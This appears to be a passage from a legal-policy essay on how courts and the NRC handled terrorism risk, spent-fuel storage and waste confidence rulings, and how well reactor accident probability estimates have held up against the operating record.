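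Even for the most severe plausible attack, the total dose was below 5 rem, the amount federal rules let nuclear workers receive each year. PG&E's experts said such a dose would raise a person's chance of dying of cancer by about 0.2 percentage points, from roughly 20 percent. The result is believable because each cask weighs up to 170 tons and encloses the fuel in steel and 30 inches of concrete. The fuel is also solid ceramic, so most of it would stay near a broken cask.

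The staff had used a conditional approach like the one Wald wanted for earthquakes. But it still had to judge likelihood when deciding which attacks were plausible, and the details were secret. In this kind of model the dose is proportional to the amount of material released, so if the staff had wrongly excluded an attack that released ten times as much, the dose could have been close to 50 rem.

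Mothers for Peace thought the staff had excluded such an attack. Its expert, Gordon Thompson, who had also testified for Orange County, described attackers igniting the zirconium alloy tubes that hold the fuel, which could contaminate a large area of land. The Commission refused to hear evidence on this scenario because the range of possible attacks was "essentially limitless" and a hearing would expose secrets. In October 2008 it ruled three to one that the environmental assessment was adequate. It also accepted the staff's opinion that an attack was improbable, though the staff's experts had said that nobody could reliably quantify the probability.

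Commissioner Gregory Jaczko dissented. He pointed out that the staff had admitted it "did not explicitly do an analysis of land contamination", and that estimating the cost of a cleanup would have required a different computer model. The staff also could not answer his technical question about a zirconium fire without hiring a contractor. He did not accept that the staff could call the probability very low while saying nobody could measure it. He proposed a closed hearing in which representatives with security clearances could argue over whether the staff's analysis covered the fire.

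The NRC had held closed hearings before. In the *Limerick* proceeding, an expert for inmates at a nearby prison read the confidential evacuation plan under a protective order. The majority answered that those disclosures concerned safety or security requirements, not NEPA, and that sharing the attack scenarios was not worth the risk.

Mothers for Peace returned to the Ninth Circuit and lost. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Thomas, 2011), the same three-judge panel held that neither statute entitled the group to a closed hearing. The panel questioned the claim that hearing other scenarios would be impracticable, since the NRC had ways of narrowing disputes. But it accepted the secrecy argument and relied on the NRC staff's assurance that they knew of the fire scenario and had not changed their conclusion.

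Together, the two rulings require the NRC to study a possible attack but leave objectors almost no way to test the study. Courts have treated other agencies similarly. According to InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law, the Ninth Circuit later accepted the Energy Department's analysis of an attack on a biological laboratory at Livermore, California. In *SDNBCC v. USDOD* (2016), the Ninth Circuit confirmed that the Navy had to consider an attack on a site in downtown San Diego, then found the Navy's study sufficient. The Department of Justice had warned in its brief that the 2006 ruling could be highly disruptive. These cases suggest that the burden is smaller than the brief predicted, though the studies also did little to help the people who had asked for them.

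### The split after *Seven County*

*Seven County* strengthened the NRC's position in 2025 without directly resolving the disagreement. The Supreme Court again relied on *Metropolitan Edison* and *Public Citizen*, which makes it harder to defend the Ninth Circuit's refusal to apply their causation test. But the Court was considering oil wells and refineries separate from the railroad under review, whereas an attack on a reactor would release radioactive material from the plant the NRC had licensed. In *Metropolitan Edison*, the justices had also set aside the effects of an actual accident as "an entirely different case". The result of the 2006 ruling could therefore stand even if its reasoning about causation does not. Ninth Circuit panels must follow the ruling unless a later Supreme Court decision is clearly irreconcilable with it.

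Changes to the statute and its regulations have also had mixed effects for objectors. Since 2023, NEPA has expressly required agencies to study "reasonably foreseeable" effects. That wording helps objectors a little, because an agency that makes operators guard against attacks evidently foresees them, but Roth had already held that foreseeability was not enough. The council's rule on unlikely catastrophes, which Thomas used to answer the worst-case argument, is no longer in force.

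The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's July 2026 proposal to cut back environmental review, *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act*, could matter more. It would exclude effects at the end of a long causal chain, which could include the effects of terrorism if the agency counted the links as Roth did.

Using the exclusion that way would extend the Third Circuit's approach to California by rule. Objectors could reply that an agency cannot change by rule what a court has held a statute to mean, and *Loper Bright* supports that argument. The NRC could answer that *Seven County* lets it decide the scope of a study. The split remains until a court chooses between those arguments, but the NRC has a better chance of winning in the Ninth Circuit than it had in 2006.

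### "Very unlikely" and "of unknown likelihood"

A well-supported estimate of one in a million gives an agency a reason to spend its time on other dangers. Having no estimate does not. Suppose the yearly chance of a successful attack is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1 million, and an analyst gives each possibility equal weight. The average is

1/2 × 1/1,000 + 1/2 × 1/1,000,000 = about 1/2,000.

Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the danger is high. The equal weights are only an assumption, and another analyst could choose different ones, but treating the chance as 1 in 1 million, or as zero, is a much more optimistic assumption.

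The Department of Justice argued instead that the council's 1986 rule covered events of "low" probability but not events that were entirely speculative and unpredictable. On that reading, an agency would have to study a catastrophe it put at one in a million but could ignore one for which it had no figure, which would reward it for not estimating the probability. The distinction does prevent objectors from demanding a study of any imaginable crime. In 1984 the D.C. Circuit sensibly refused to make a federal agency study whether criminals might tamper with liquor in plastic bottles. A fairer test would require evidence, apart from the objector's fears, that the threat is credible. The threat to nuclear plants meets that test, since the NRC itself requires them to have armed guards.

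Under Vermeule's theory of deference, a court would accept even an optimistic assumption about an unknown likelihood, but only if the agency had first done whatever inexpensive research it could. The NRC's staff drafted its study of the Diablo Canyon casks in about three months, so the agency's earlier refusal to do any study is hard to defend even under his theory.

If Bazelon was right that ignorance is itself an environmental cost, an agency must account for not knowing how likely an attack is. Assuming that the attack succeeds is a good way to begin. At Diablo Canyon, that assumption was enough to reach a decision because the calculated dose was small. The dose from an attack on a reactor near a large city might not be small.

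When the likelihood of an attack is unknown, there is no official probability to test. Experts can still dispute how much radioactive material would escape from a broken cask or whether its fuel could catch fire. Jaczko's proposed closed hearing would have let someone with a security clearance question the NRC's staff about both.

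## Waste storage when the predicted repository does not open

In 1983 the Supreme Court upheld the zero-release assumption partly because another NRC proceeding would consider whether a repository would exist. The NRC's answer in that proceeding included a date, so people can check it against what happened, which they cannot do with a 1 in 40 million chance of a meteorite strike. The agency first expected a repository by 2007–2009, then by 2025, and then "when necessary". No American repository for spent fuel has opened, and nearly all of the fuel is still at the plants that used it.

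### Two crowded pools

The proceeding grew out of the D.C. Circuit's *Minnesota v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1979). Early reactors had small spent-fuel pools because their owners expected to ship the fuel away once it had cooled. By the late 1970s there was almost nowhere to ship it, partly because President Carter had suspended commercial reprocessing over fears about the spread of plutonium. Without more storage space, Vermont Yankee and the Prairie Island plant in Minnesota would soon have had to shut down, so their owners asked permission to pack the fuel more tightly, which would more than triple each pool's capacity. Opponents wanted the NRC to consider first whether the pools might become permanent storage sites after the operating licenses expired in 2007–2009.

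The agency's Appeal Board thought the question was whether it was "reasonably probable" that no other site would be available by then. It took no evidence on this and relied instead on a 1977 statement by the Commission. In that statement, the Commission refused NRDC's request to stop licensing reactors and expressed "reasonable confidence" that safe disposal would come in due course. Commissioner Bradford objected that no hearing had ever tested that confidence.

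Judge Leventhal wrote the opinion. He had argued in *Ethyl* that judges must learn enough science to review technical decisions. He told the NRC to determine whether there was reasonable assurance of an off-site solution by 2007–2009 and, if not, whether the fuel could safely stay where it was. The agency could answer by rule, without cross-examination, because the answer "can never rise above a prediction" and so resembled a legislative judgment. He left the license changes in force because canceling them would effectively have closed the plants.

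The opponents had accepted that a reasonable probability of success was enough, so the court did not have to decide how large a chance of failure the NRC could tolerate. Judge Edward Tamm agreed with the result but stressed that both NEPA and the Atomic Energy Act required the NRC to answer these questions. In the 1976 case on Table S-3, he had written that NEPA forbids "reckless decisions to mortgage the future for the present".

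### From 2007 to "when necessary"

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened its proceeding that October and published the Waste Confidence Decision in August 1984. It found, among other things, that burial in a mined repository was technically feasible and that plants could store spent fuel safely until a repository opened. It later revised both the date and the period of safe storage:

| Decision | Expected repository | Safe storage at the plant after its license ends |
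|---|---|---|
| 1984 | By 2007–2009 | At least 30 years |
| 1990 | By 2025 | At least 30 years |
| 2010 | "When necessary" | At least 60 years |

Between 1984 and 1990 the repository's expected opening moved back by 16 to 18 years, or nearly three years for every year that passed. A date that slips this quickly suggests that the forecast left out the main cause of delay. The NRC reviewed the findings again in 1999 and changed nothing. In 2010 it dropped the date and predicted only that a repository would be ready before storage at the plants stopped being safe. Unlike the earlier predictions, this one could not be proved wrong for many decades.

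The NRC's predictions about waste storage have been more accurate on engineering than on politics. Pools have leaked, but pools and casks have so far held the fuel without a major release, and specialists still favor deep burial. The agency was wrong about whether a state would accept a repository and whether presidents and Congress would stick to a plan. Its expertise in reactors gives courts little reason to defer to its political predictions.

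### Salt, Yucca Mountain and a burst drum

The zero in Table S-3 combined two predictions: that someone would build a repository and that it would not leak after closure. Events have tested only the first.

The table assumed burial in bedded salt, a plan that had run into problems before the table's first version appeared. In 1970 the AEC tentatively chose an old salt mine at Lyons, Kansas, but it abandoned the site within two years, after learning that old oil and gas wells had pierced the salt nearby. The Energy Department later shortlisted salt beds in Deaf Smith County, Texas, along with sites in other kinds of rock at Hanford, Washington, and Yucca Mountain, Nevada. In 1987 Congress told the department to study only Yucca Mountain, because examining three sites was taking too much time and money, according to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental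 Protection Agency* (2004). The Texas salt was therefore never fully investigated. The NRC kept the table anyway and was still citing it in court in 2012.

Congress approved Yucca Mountain in 2002 over Nevada's objection, and the Energy Department applied for a license in 2008. Two years later the Obama administration moved to withdraw the application. A memo for a House hearing, reproduced in Hill Heat's *Nuclear Spent Fuel Policy* (2026), attributes the withdrawal to policy rather than technical reasons. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit ordered the NRC to resume its review, and in 2015 its staff found that the repository could reasonably be expected to protect public health for a million years. Nevada and others still dispute the science. About 300 contentions remain unresolved, and Congress has not funded the hearings.

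Yucca Mountain's history is strong evidence against the NRC's confidence that a repository would open on time. It is weaker evidence about leakage, because nobody has buried any waste there. But the design is hard to reconcile with the NRC's assumption of zero release. The Energy Department expected the metal containers to leak or fail thousands of years from now and counted on the surrounding rock to dilute what escaped. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited the resulting dose to 15 millirem a year for the most exposed neighbor, about a twentieth of natural background radiation in the United States. The official view had therefore become that the release would be small, as the NRC had also argued when it defended the zero-release assumption.

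The United States has one deep repository, the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, in bedded salt near Carlsbad, New Mexico. It opened in 1999 for plutonium-contaminated waste from the weapons program, and federal law bars it from accepting spent fuel. On February 14, 2014, a drum from the Los Alamos laboratory burst underground because workers had packed it with an organic cat litter that reacted with nitrate salts in the waste. Some plutonium and americium reached the surface through the ventilation system, more than 20 workers received low doses of radiation, and the repository accepted no waste for almost three years.

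The zero-release assumption applied only to a sealed repository, so this accident did not disprove it. The salt did not fail, and the ventilation shafts that carried the material upward would be closed in a sealed repository. The accident does count against the list of dangers used to support the assumption. The NRC had calculated the chances of meteorites, faults and groundwater, but this release began with a packing mistake. Carlsbad also shows that the government can build a salt repository and persuade a community to accept it. However, spent fuel gives off much more heat than most of the waste there, and heat can draw brine through salt toward the containers.

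### A safety limit that ended before the peak

The EPA's radiation limit for Yucca Mountain covered the first 10,000 years, although many of the doses it was meant to prevent would come later. The waste includes neptunium-237, which has a half-life of more than two million years. In 1995 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences found that the greatest risk might come tens or hundreds of thousands of years after burial. The committee thought scientists could assess most of the geology for about a million years, and it recommended that the limit apply at the time of greatest risk.

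A container that stayed intact for 12,000 years and then released everything would pass a 10,000-year test. The cutoff has the same defect as the AEC's old Class Nine label for severe accidents, which also removed the worst outcomes from the decision before anyone compared them with a standard.

The EPA applied its dose limit only to the first 10,000 years because it doubted that computer models could give meaningful results over hundreds of thousands of years, and because it used the same period for other hazardous waste. The Energy Department called a much longer period "unprecedented, unworkable, and probably unimplementable". The EPA required the department to calculate and publish the peak dose after 10,000 years but set no limit on it, so even a very high dose would not have blocked the license.

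The D.C. Circuit struck down the 10,000-year cutoff in 2004 without deciding whether it was scientifically reasonable. In 1992 Congress had required the EPA to make its standards "based upon and consistent with" the Academy's recommendations, and the Academy had expressly rejected 10,000 years. The court found no reading of the statute that allowed the EPA to contradict that advice. It added that the case might have been very different if the agency had started with the time of peak dose and then adjusted the cutoff for policy reasons.

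Without that clause in the statute, the EPA would have had a good chance of winning, because *Baltimore Gas* supports deference to the agency on how far to trust a model of the distant future. Congress had done what critics of the NRC wanted courts to do, by having someone outside the agency examine the science and giving the result legal force, so the judges only had to compare the EPA's rule with those findings. In 2008 the EPA kept the 15-millirem limit for the first 10,000 years and added a limit of 100 millirem a year up to one million years.

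The court also held that a harm far in the future could give someone standing to sue. Ed Goedhart lived in Amargosa Valley, 18 miles from the mountain, and feared for his groundwater. Radioactive material might take thousands of years to get there, but the judges held that the plan to bury 70,000 metric tons of waste near his home was a sufficient injury.

### Why "reasonable assurance" was not enough

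Four states, several environmental groups and the Prairie Island Indian Community challenged the 2010 findings. The community's land lies near one of the plants in the 1979 case. In *New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012), a unanimous three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit, including Chief Judge David Sentelle, set the findings aside.

The NRC said it had only answered the question the court asked in 1979, and that its answer did not license any facility. Sentelle replied that the findings settled the waste question in every later licensing case, and that nobody could reopen them there. The NRC therefore had to prepare an environmental impact statement or explain convincingly why the effects would be insignificant.

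The Commission had done neither for the possibility that no repository would open. It had found "reasonable assurance" that one would be available when necessary. Under NEPA, however, an agency may ignore an event's consequences only if the event is remote and speculative, and the court called reasonable assurance "a far cry" from that. If reasonable assurance means 95 percent confidence, the chance of failure is 1 in 20. The limit the Commission set for aircraft crashes at Skull Valley was one in a million a year, or about 1 in 17,000 over 60 years. A 1 in 20 chance is more than 800 times as large.

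Reasonable assurance can be a sensible basis for letting a plant run, since no regulator can wait for certainty. The agency's mistake was to rely on the same standard when assessing the effects of waste storage, where it also needed to consider what would happen if no repository opened. The agency pointed to Table S-3, but the table assumed that a repository existed and so could not describe the effects of not having one. Sentelle remarked that the agency's only long-term plan seemed to be to hope that someone would build a repository.

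The judges shared the challengers' doubts that anyone would build a repository, but they left the NRC's prediction in place and asked what would follow if it proved wrong. They did not rule on how likely a repository was, or on whether an agency's reading of politics deserves deference. That is why the ruling is compatible with *Baltimore Gas*. In 1983 the Supreme Court could leave the availability of a repository to the waste confidence proceeding, but by 2012 the judges were reviewing that proceeding itself, and the NRC had no other proceeding to which it could defer the question.

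### Leaks that had done no harm yet

The NRC had also doubled the period for which it considered fuel safe to store at a closed plant, from 30 years to 60. It acknowledged that several pools had leaked into groundwater but found the near-term health effects negligible. Sentelle objected that this finding was about past leaks, while the decision concerned 30 more years of storage in aging pools. He reasoned that the earlier leaks might have been harmless because of their location or "sheer luck".

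A few harmless leaks are weak evidence that the next one will be harmless. If 1 leak in 10 contaminated someone's well, ten leaks in a row would still all be harmless about 35 percent of the time. The danger would grow if older pools leaked more often. An NRC task force had reported in 2006 that some leaks had affected groundwater, or could have, when measured against drinking-water standards.

The NRC also relied on its inspection program and on improvements that the task force had recommended. The court answered that nobody had yet tested the improvements. It thought that by citing inspections, the NRC was in effect promising that pools would not leak because the NRC was "on duty". The court did not deny that inspectors reduce the risk, but their presence could not replace a study of how pools age over what might be nearly a century.

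### One side of the scale

The NRC had examined pool fires more thoroughly, but it considered only their probability. It argued that this probability was so low that no consequence could outweigh it. The challengers argued that the NRC had to prepare a full impact statement unless the risk was remote and speculative.

Sentelle rejected both positions. An agency may skip analyzing the consequences only if their probability is effectively zero. If the probability is merely low, the agency must estimate the harm and weigh it together with the probability, and may still conclude that the risk is insignificant. A court would give that conclusion considerable deference, but only after the NRC had "put the weights on both sides of the scale."

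The agency's argument required an upper limit on the harm, because a fire near a large city could pose a far greater risk than an equally likely fire at a remote plant.

The court let the NRC keep its generic approach. Sentelle wrote that judges must be "most deferential" to the agency's technical work, but the NRC had not done enough of it to earn that deference. In August 2012 the Commission stopped issuing final reactor licenses that depended on the findings, and it did not resume for two years, while its staff prepared a full generic impact statement. As in 1976, a court had prompted a study of waste that the agency had not thought necessary.

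### The second study

New York and other states, NRDC and the Prairie Island community also challenged the 2014 replacement rule. The D.C. Circuit ruled against them in *New York v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2016), again in an opinion by Sentelle. The panel also included Brett Kavanaugh, who later wrote the Supreme Court's opinion in *Seven County*.

The challengers' best point was that the NRC's figures did not cover the worst sites. In 2012 the court had thought a generic study especially suitable because the agency used "conservative bounding assumptions", which are chosen so that the estimate should exceed the true harm at every plant. Sentelle now conceded that the new study was not bounding "in a strict sense". Its earthquake data for pool fires covered about 70 percent of reactor sites. It based its estimates of the consequences on two sites, Surry in Virginia, with 300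 people per square mile, and one near Lake Michigan, with 860. The higher density was at the 90th percentile, and the NRC admitted that a fire could do more harm where more people lived.

New York's obvious example was the Indian Point plant, north of New York City. About 17 million people lived within 50 miles of it, or roughly 2,200 per square mile, two and a half times the density at the Lake Michigan site. The NRC answered that population density does not change the average risk to an individual. This is true, but density does affect the total number of people harmed and the value of any measure that would prevent a fire. Becker had made this point about Limerick in the Third Circuit's 1989 decision. Sentelle noted that the decision did not bind his court and did not rule out a generic answer in a later rule.

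The court upheld the study because the NRC had explained why it thought its fire estimates were cautious, analyzed how earthquake risk varies, and described what might make the danger higher or lower than at the two sites. A generic study had to be "thorough and comprehensive", but the court now said that bounding assumptions had never been essential. The court also relied on the NRC's waiver process for plants with special circumstances, which the challengers called illusory. The judges said they expected the NRC to consider serious requests properly and noted that a court could review a refusal.

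The court accepted the second analysis largely because the NRC had filled the gaps the court identified in 2012. The agency had now studied what would happen without a repository, how pools might leak in future and what a fire would do. The remaining objections concerned the quality of those studies, and the court deferred to the agency on them. Such deference is reasonable in disputes about models. It was less convincing on population density, where the agency itself had stated the direction of the error, and a judge could see without engineering expertise that a study stopping at the 90th percentile leaves out the most crowded tenth of sites.

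In 2012 the court rejected the NRC's monitoring as an answer to concerns about leaks, but in 2016 it counted monitoring in the agency's favor when considering sudden large leaks. By then, the NRC had also analyzed the leaks themselves.

### If no repository is ever built

NRDC complained that the new study still gave no probability that the country would fail to find a site. The court thought a discussion in words was enough, because the NRC's rules require numbers only where practicable and NRDC had not explained how anyone could calculate this probability. Becker had similarly faulted the objectors at Limerick for failing to propose a way of measuring sabotage.

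The NRC had a better answer on waste storage than on sabotage, because it had examined the consequences of storing fuel at the surface indefinitely. If those consequences are acceptable, the probability that no repository opens matters much less. Wald had wanted the same approach to earthquakes at Diablo Canyon, with an emergency plan that assumed an accident had happened.

The study's description of indefinite storage as tolerable depended on a new prediction. The NRC assumed that operators would empty the pools within 60 years of a reactor's closure, that someone would then replace the dry casks every 100 years, and that institutions would guard the fuel forever. It acknowledged that a loss of institutional control would be "catastrophic" but called the probability "remote". The court found the assumption reasonable and even necessary, because nobody could estimate the effects of storage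 without it.

Over 10,000 years, the schedule requires replacing every cask 100 times. Even a small yearly chance of institutional failure adds up over such periods. A chance of 1 in 10,000 each year, for example, becomes 1 percent over a century, about 10 percent over 1,000 years and 63 percent over 10,000. The NRC assumed that institutional controls would be permanent, but at Yucca Mountain the EPA had assumed that warning signs and guards would disappear with time, and the Academy had been unable to say how long they would last.

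The NRC made an engineering assumption that casks would be replaced, and it had evidence that they degrade slowly. It also assumed that the institutions would survive, which is the kind of prediction it had already got wrong about the repository. A better study would have estimated the harm from abandoned casks after, say, 500 years, and how likely abandonment would have to be to affect a license.

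### Who may challenge a storage license

Plants can reduce the amount of spent fuel they hold by moving it to a large storage site elsewhere. In 2021 the NRC gave Interim Storage Partners a renewable 40-year license for one in west Texas. Texas and Fasken Land and Minerals, a local landowner, argued that federal law does not allow private storage of spent fuel away from a reactor, and the Fifth Circuit agreed.

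The Supreme Court reversed in June 2025 without settling that question, because neither challenger had been a party to the licensing proceeding, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). Texas had only sent comments, and the NRC had refused Fasken's request to join. Justice Gorsuch, dissenting, thought both had taken part in the proceeding, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Supreme Court rules against Texas in interim storage case* (2025).

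The ruling gives the NRC some control over who can take it to court, since the agency decides whom to admit. An objector it turns away can ask a court to review that refusal, but the court then mostly considers whether the objection met the rules for admission. Generic rules can be open to challenge by more people, because courts have generally treated those who comment on a proposed rule as parties to the rulemaking. That is how New York and NRDC could challenge the storage rule.

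### Disposal policy in December 2026

According to the House memo, the country had more than 99,000 tons of commercial spent fuel at 75 sites in 33 states, and the total was growing by about 2,000 tons a year. About a quarter of the sites no longer have a working reactor. Yucca Mountain could not hold all the fuel even if it opened, because the law caps the repository at 70,000 metric tons. Finland licensed the world's first permanent repository for spent fuel in October, according to Joule Post's *95,000 Tons of Spent Nuclear Fuel Sit in Pools and Casks* (2026). The NRC was therefore probably right that permanent disposal is technically feasible.

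The government promised to start taking utilities' spent fuel by January 31, 1998, and has paid them $12.2 billion for missing that date. The Energy Department estimates that the government may owe up to $44 billion more. Taxpayers provide this money because the courts have ruled that the government cannot use the disposal fund that electricity customers paid into. That fund holds $51 billion. The department stopped collecting the customers' fee in 2014, after the D.C. Circuit held that it could not charge for a disposal program it had abandoned. Judge George Edwards had warned in 1982 that the public might have to pay for waste costs that Table S-3 left out.

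In January 2026 the Trump administration's Energy Department invited states to volunteer to host "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", which could combine fuel manufacture, reprocessing, storage and disposal. It named five candidates in July and later added a sixth. On December 1 it moved Utah, Tennessee and Oklahoma on to drafting host agreements, as reported in KSL's *Utah moves 1 step closer to hosting nuclear energy campus*. The department had hoped to open the first facilities in 2027, but the December announcement gave no timetable. Utah's proposed site is in Tooele County, which also contains Skull Valley, where the state spent years fighting a private storage site. Utah's governor now supports the campus for the jobs and investment, while local campaigners fear that the state will become the nation's dumping ground.

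A host agreement would not by itself create a repository. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in August that Yucca Mountain is still the only candidate site the law authorizes, though Congress has refused to fund it. Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a House subcommittee in April that the department would probably have to work with Congress on the disposal law, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOE's Wright Says He'll Work With Congress on Nuclear Waste Law* (2026).

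## How well the accident estimates have held up

The NRC's predicted repository dates turned out to be wrong. Accident estimates are harder to check because no single plant runs for anything close to 10,000 years, but the world's reactors have together run for longer than that. Their record matters to the argument over deference because a court that accepts a core damage frequency on the ground that engineers calculated it assumes that engineers calculate such figures reasonably well.

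### Predicted and actual accidents

Five commercial reactors have had core melts: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, compared these with about 15,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, which gives one melt per 3,000 reactor-years. At the international guideline for new plants, one melt per 100,000 reactor-years, they would have expected 0.15 melts in that time, with an 86 percent chance of none. More than 400 reactors have kept running since then, bringing the total to at least 18,000 reactor-years by late 2026, with no further melt.

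The three melts at Fukushima had a single cause, so it is fairer to count them as one accident. That leaves three accidents to compare with the main estimates. If accidents happen independently and at a steady rate, the chances over 18,000 reactor-years are:

| Estimated rate of core melts | Accidents expected | Chance of three or more | Chance of three or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 (Kendall, 1976) | 9 | 99% | 2% |
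| 1 in 4,000 (top of WASH-1400's range) | 4.5 | 83% | 34% |
| 1 in 10,000 (NRC benchmark) | 1.8 | 27% | 89% |
| 1 in 20,000 (WASH-1400) | 0.9 | 6% | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 (low end of the NRC's 1990 study) | 0.18 | Under 0.1% | Over 99.9% |

By this measure, both sides at the 1976 Charlotte hearing were probably wrong. Kendall's figure predicts too many accidents and the central figure in WASH-1400 too few, though the top of that study's range fits well. The same measure practically rules out a worldwide average of 1 in 100,000 but not the NRC's benchmark of 1 in 10,000.

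The test is unfair to the American studies in one way, because they did not cover Soviet or Japanese plants. The United States had 95 operating reactors in March 2026, according to Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026), and American experience now totals about 5,000 reactor-years with one core melt. The chance of at least one melt in that time was 22 percent if WASH-1400 was right, and the chance of no more than one was 29 percent if Kendall was right. Half a century of American operation therefore gives little basis for choosing between the two estimates, even though they differ by a factor of ten.

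The observed rate also depends on which accidents and reactor-years are counted. Counting every melted core worldwide gives about 1 in 3,600 reactor-years, and counting Fukushima as one accident gives 1 in 6,000. Some analysts would leave out Chernobyl because no Western regulator would have licensed its design, but they should then also leave out the years that similar Soviet reactors ran without melting. Fermi 1, the experimental reactor near Detroit that the unions fought in 1961, partially melted in 1966 after a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant. Most counts omit it because the plant was small and unusual. Including it would double the American rate to about 1 in 2,500.

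The United States has had no core melt in about 4,200 reactor-years of operation since 1979. That record is statistically compatible with a rate as high as 1 in 1,400 per reactor-year. It is also consistent with the NRC's benchmark rate, which would give a 66 percent chance of no accident over that period.

### The 50-50 estimate

In his 1986 dissent in the *Limerick* case, Commissioner Asselstine cited an official estimate of a 50-50 chance of another serious American accident within 20 years, or about one per 2,900 reactor-years. Of the official estimates, this came closest to a public forecast. According to Becker, Asselstine considered the risk unacceptable, particularly near large cities.

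No such accident followed, but this is only weak evidence that the 50-50 estimate was too high. The chance of 20 years without an accident was 50 percent under that estimate and 82 percent at the benchmark rate of 1 in 10,000. Someone who thought the two rates equally plausible in 1986 should have put the odds at about 62 to 38 in favor of the lower rate by 2006.

Another 20 years without an accident strengthens the evidence. The chance of no accident in 40 years is 25 percent at the higher rate and 67 percent at the lower, so a person who first thought the two rates equally likely would now give the lower one a probability of about 73 percent. This is modest evidence that American plants are safer than the NRC feared in the 1980s. It does not show that the NRC was wrong then, because the plants have changed since, partly in response to such fears.

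### Forecasts from the cost of accidents

Core melts are so rare that some researchers have studied a larger set of events. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, collected 174 accidents and incidents at nuclear plants, mines and other fuel facilities since 1946. They included any event that killed someone or did at least $50,000 in damage, and gave each a cost in 2013 dollars, counting every death as $6 million. They estimated separately how often events costing over $20 million happened and how the costs were distributed.

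The rate of costly events per reactor began falling in the 1970s, then leveled off after Chernobyl at two or three a year per 1,000 reactors. The median cost of an event fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterward. But the most expensive accidents became more extreme, and Fukushima accounted for about 60 percent of the damage from all 174 events. The model gave a 50 percent chance of an accident as costly as Three Mile Island within ten years, and of one as costly as Fukushima within 50.

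The forecast also gave even odds of an accident on the scale of Three Mile Island within ten years, and none occurred. Wheatley and colleagues had warned of "tremendous estimation uncertainty", and their later work supports that warning. Using 216 events, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette estimated that it would take 60 to 150 years for the chance of another accident as costly as Fukushima to reach 50%. Because adding a few dozen events can triple the forecast, it is too unstable to replace a PRA.

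Cost is also a different measure from core damage. An accident can be expensive without melting a core, and its cost depends on property values and on how thoroughly a government cleans up. But the method includes events that a PRA may leave out, and it usually produces higher estimates. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) concluded that official analysis underestimated the frequency of nuclear events costing over $1 billion by a factor of about 100.

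### Near misses

In July 2024, Unit 1 at the South Texas Project lost outside power and shut down automatically. The emergency generators and pumps started, and nothing was damaged. The NRC calculated that, given the loss of power, the chance of core damage had been 4 in a million. The agency calls such an event a precursor, and precursors are far more common than accidents.

Analysts can estimate core damage frequency from precursors. For each event, they use a PRA to calculate the chance that what happened would have gone on to damage the core. They then add up these chances and divide by the reactor-years of operation. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 reactor-years include 40 events with a 1 in 10,000 chance each and one event with a 1 in 100 chance. The chances add up to 0.014, which gives an estimate of one core damage event per 71,000 reactor-years. The single serious event accounts for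 more than two-thirds of that total.

The results for the United States are fairly reassuring. Wheatley and colleagues estimated that the American core damage frequency from 1980 onward was about 1 in 17,000 per reactor-year. An earlier NRC analysis had put the frequency for 1969–1979 at about 1 in 430, nearly 50 times the central estimate in WASH-1400. The early plants look much more dangerous than WASH-1400 suggested, while the later ones look about as safe as their PRAs indicate. Wheatley and colleagues' agreement with the PRAs is more persuasive because two of them had also worked on the pessimistic 2015 study of accident costs, though a third worked at a Swiss nuclear plant.

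Outside the United States, the estimate was about 1 in 9,000 for northern and western Europe with Canada. For Japan, South Korea and India, it was 1 in 7,000 without the events of March 2011 and 1 in 740 with them. Events on a single day raised the estimate almost tenfold, so an analyst in 2010 could have studied every precursor in Japan and still missed most of the danger. These figures are also rough, because the researchers converted them from scores on an international severity scale.

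The *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter 2025) listed 74 precursors for 2015–2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the program began. The NRC took this as evidence that its oversight was working. But two of the 74 events, both losses of outside power, carried about 65 percent of the total risk, and that total showed no clear trend. Losing outside power and then the emergency generators is a well-known route to a meltdown, and generators failed in 16 of the precursors from the last three years, which equaled the worst three-year total on record.

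Precursor studies are not a fully independent check, because the probability attached to each near miss comes from a PRA. If the model omits a way for two systems to fail together, the near miss will look safer than it was. The NRC's models had not captured 30 percent of the significant American precursors between 2000 and 2010. Analysts could add those events to the models afterward, but they cannot do that for a sequence that has not yet begun to happen.

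### The critics' case and the engineers' reply

Kendall's Union of Concerned Scientists has long argued that PRAs assume plants are in better condition than they are. Lochbaum (2000), in *Failing the Grade*, listed assumptions that contradicted experience. Analysts assumed that plants met every safety requirement, though owners reported over a thousand violations a year. They also assumed that designs were sound, though owners reported hundreds of design problems, and that aging did no harm. Many violations have no bearing on a core melt, so these counts do not show how large the error was, but all three assumptions lower the estimated risk.

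Lochbaum's comparison of nearly identical plants is stronger evidence. Wolf Creek in Kansas and Callaway in Missouri share a standard design, yet their owners' estimates of the chance that certain events would damage the core differed by a factor of 10 to 20. Watts Bar and Sequoyah, both in Tennessee, have the same design and the same owner. Their estimated accident rates at first differed by a factor of 13, but only by a factor of two after the owner recalculated. A gap that shrinks this much on recalculation probably came mostly from the analysis, although twin plants can also differ in their sites and equipment.

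The NRC has since endorsed an industry standard for PRAs, which partly answers this complaint, but differences in assumptions and scope still usually prevent a fair comparison between plants. To address this, Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette (2022), in *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models*, built simplified models of common reactor types. They also included failures that typical PRAs omit, in which bad management or faulty procedures weaken many systems at once. Their results still agreed well with published PRAs, which suggests that the detailed models are not wildly wrong about accidents that start inside the plant.

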